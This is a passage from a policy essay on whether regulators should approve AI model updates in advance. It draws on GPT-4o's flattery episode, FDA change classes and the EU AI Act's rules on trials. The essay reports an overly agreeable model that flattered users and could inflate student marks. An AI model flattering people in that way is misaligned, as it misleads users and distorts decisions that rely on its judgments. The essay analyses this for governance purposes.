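The result is different for companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a vendor had used the same version of GPT-4o in a high-risk system for evaluating students. An overly agreeable model might have given higher marks to confident answers, which could affect the system's accuracy. The vendor might then have had to do a new conformity assessment, even though OpenAI made the change and had no such duty for ChatGPT.

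### The case for prior approval

Prior approval would let someone outside the company object to an update before it harms anyone. This matters most for products with hundreds of millions of users, and for harm that a rollback cannot undo. Prior approval would also let a regulator require equivalence tests, so a company could not release an update merely because it had found no serious problem.

An outside reviewer, such as a regulator, would also have less reason than the company to discount a few testers' unease about an update, because it would gain nothing from users' enthusiasm for it.

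The main objection to requiring advance notice is that waiting can prolong a danger. If OpenAI had needed to give a regulator 30 days' notice before editing the system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, the faulty version could have stayed in use for another month. In this case, OpenAI could easily restore the previous version instead, which a regulator would presumably already have approved.

The objection is stronger when no safe earlier version exists. Suppose someone finds a way of wording requests that makes every recent version of a model explain how to build a weapon. Restoring an old version would not help, so the company would have to release a new filter or retrain the model, and each day of review would give more people time to use the method. The company could withdraw the model, but that would cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on it.

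Drug regulators have partly solved this problem by letting companies make some protective changes as soon as the FDA receives the filing. A similar class for AI could let developers tighten a filter, switch off a tool or restore an approved version immediately. The regulator would review the change afterward.

Deciding which changes belong in that class would be harder. Unlike an extra quality test for tablets, a stricter filter changes what users receive. It might stop a model from giving instructions for self-harm but also from talking to someone who needs help. Companies would also have a reason to describe ordinary updates as safety fixes. A regulator could limit this abuse by making emergency releases expire unless the company submits full evidence within a few weeks.

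Prior approval could also make the cause of a fault harder to find, because companies will tend to combine many changes in one release if every filing takes months. Schnurr has a related concern that if regulators define substantial modifications too broadly under the AI Act, companies may put off improving their systems to avoid another assessment.

That concern deserves serious consideration, though companies that would have to pay for reassessment, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the CERRE project. Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions. The FDA's record of finishing reviews on time suggests that the problem is manageable for some products, but the agency relies on specialist staff and established tests, and drugs usually change much less often than ChatGPT.

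Regulators would also have to decide whether a company needs approval before it tries a new version on users. Developers often send a small share of requests to a new version and compare the results. Schnurr points out that the AI Act has a regulated route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but apparently none for general-purpose models. If such a trial counted as a release, a company would need approval before it could collect some of the evidence the approval should be based on. But exempting all trials would let a company expose millions of people to an unapproved version by calling the release a trial. Drug regulators deal with this by authorizing human trials separately and limiting who takes part. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum number of users, a time limit and conditions for stopping.
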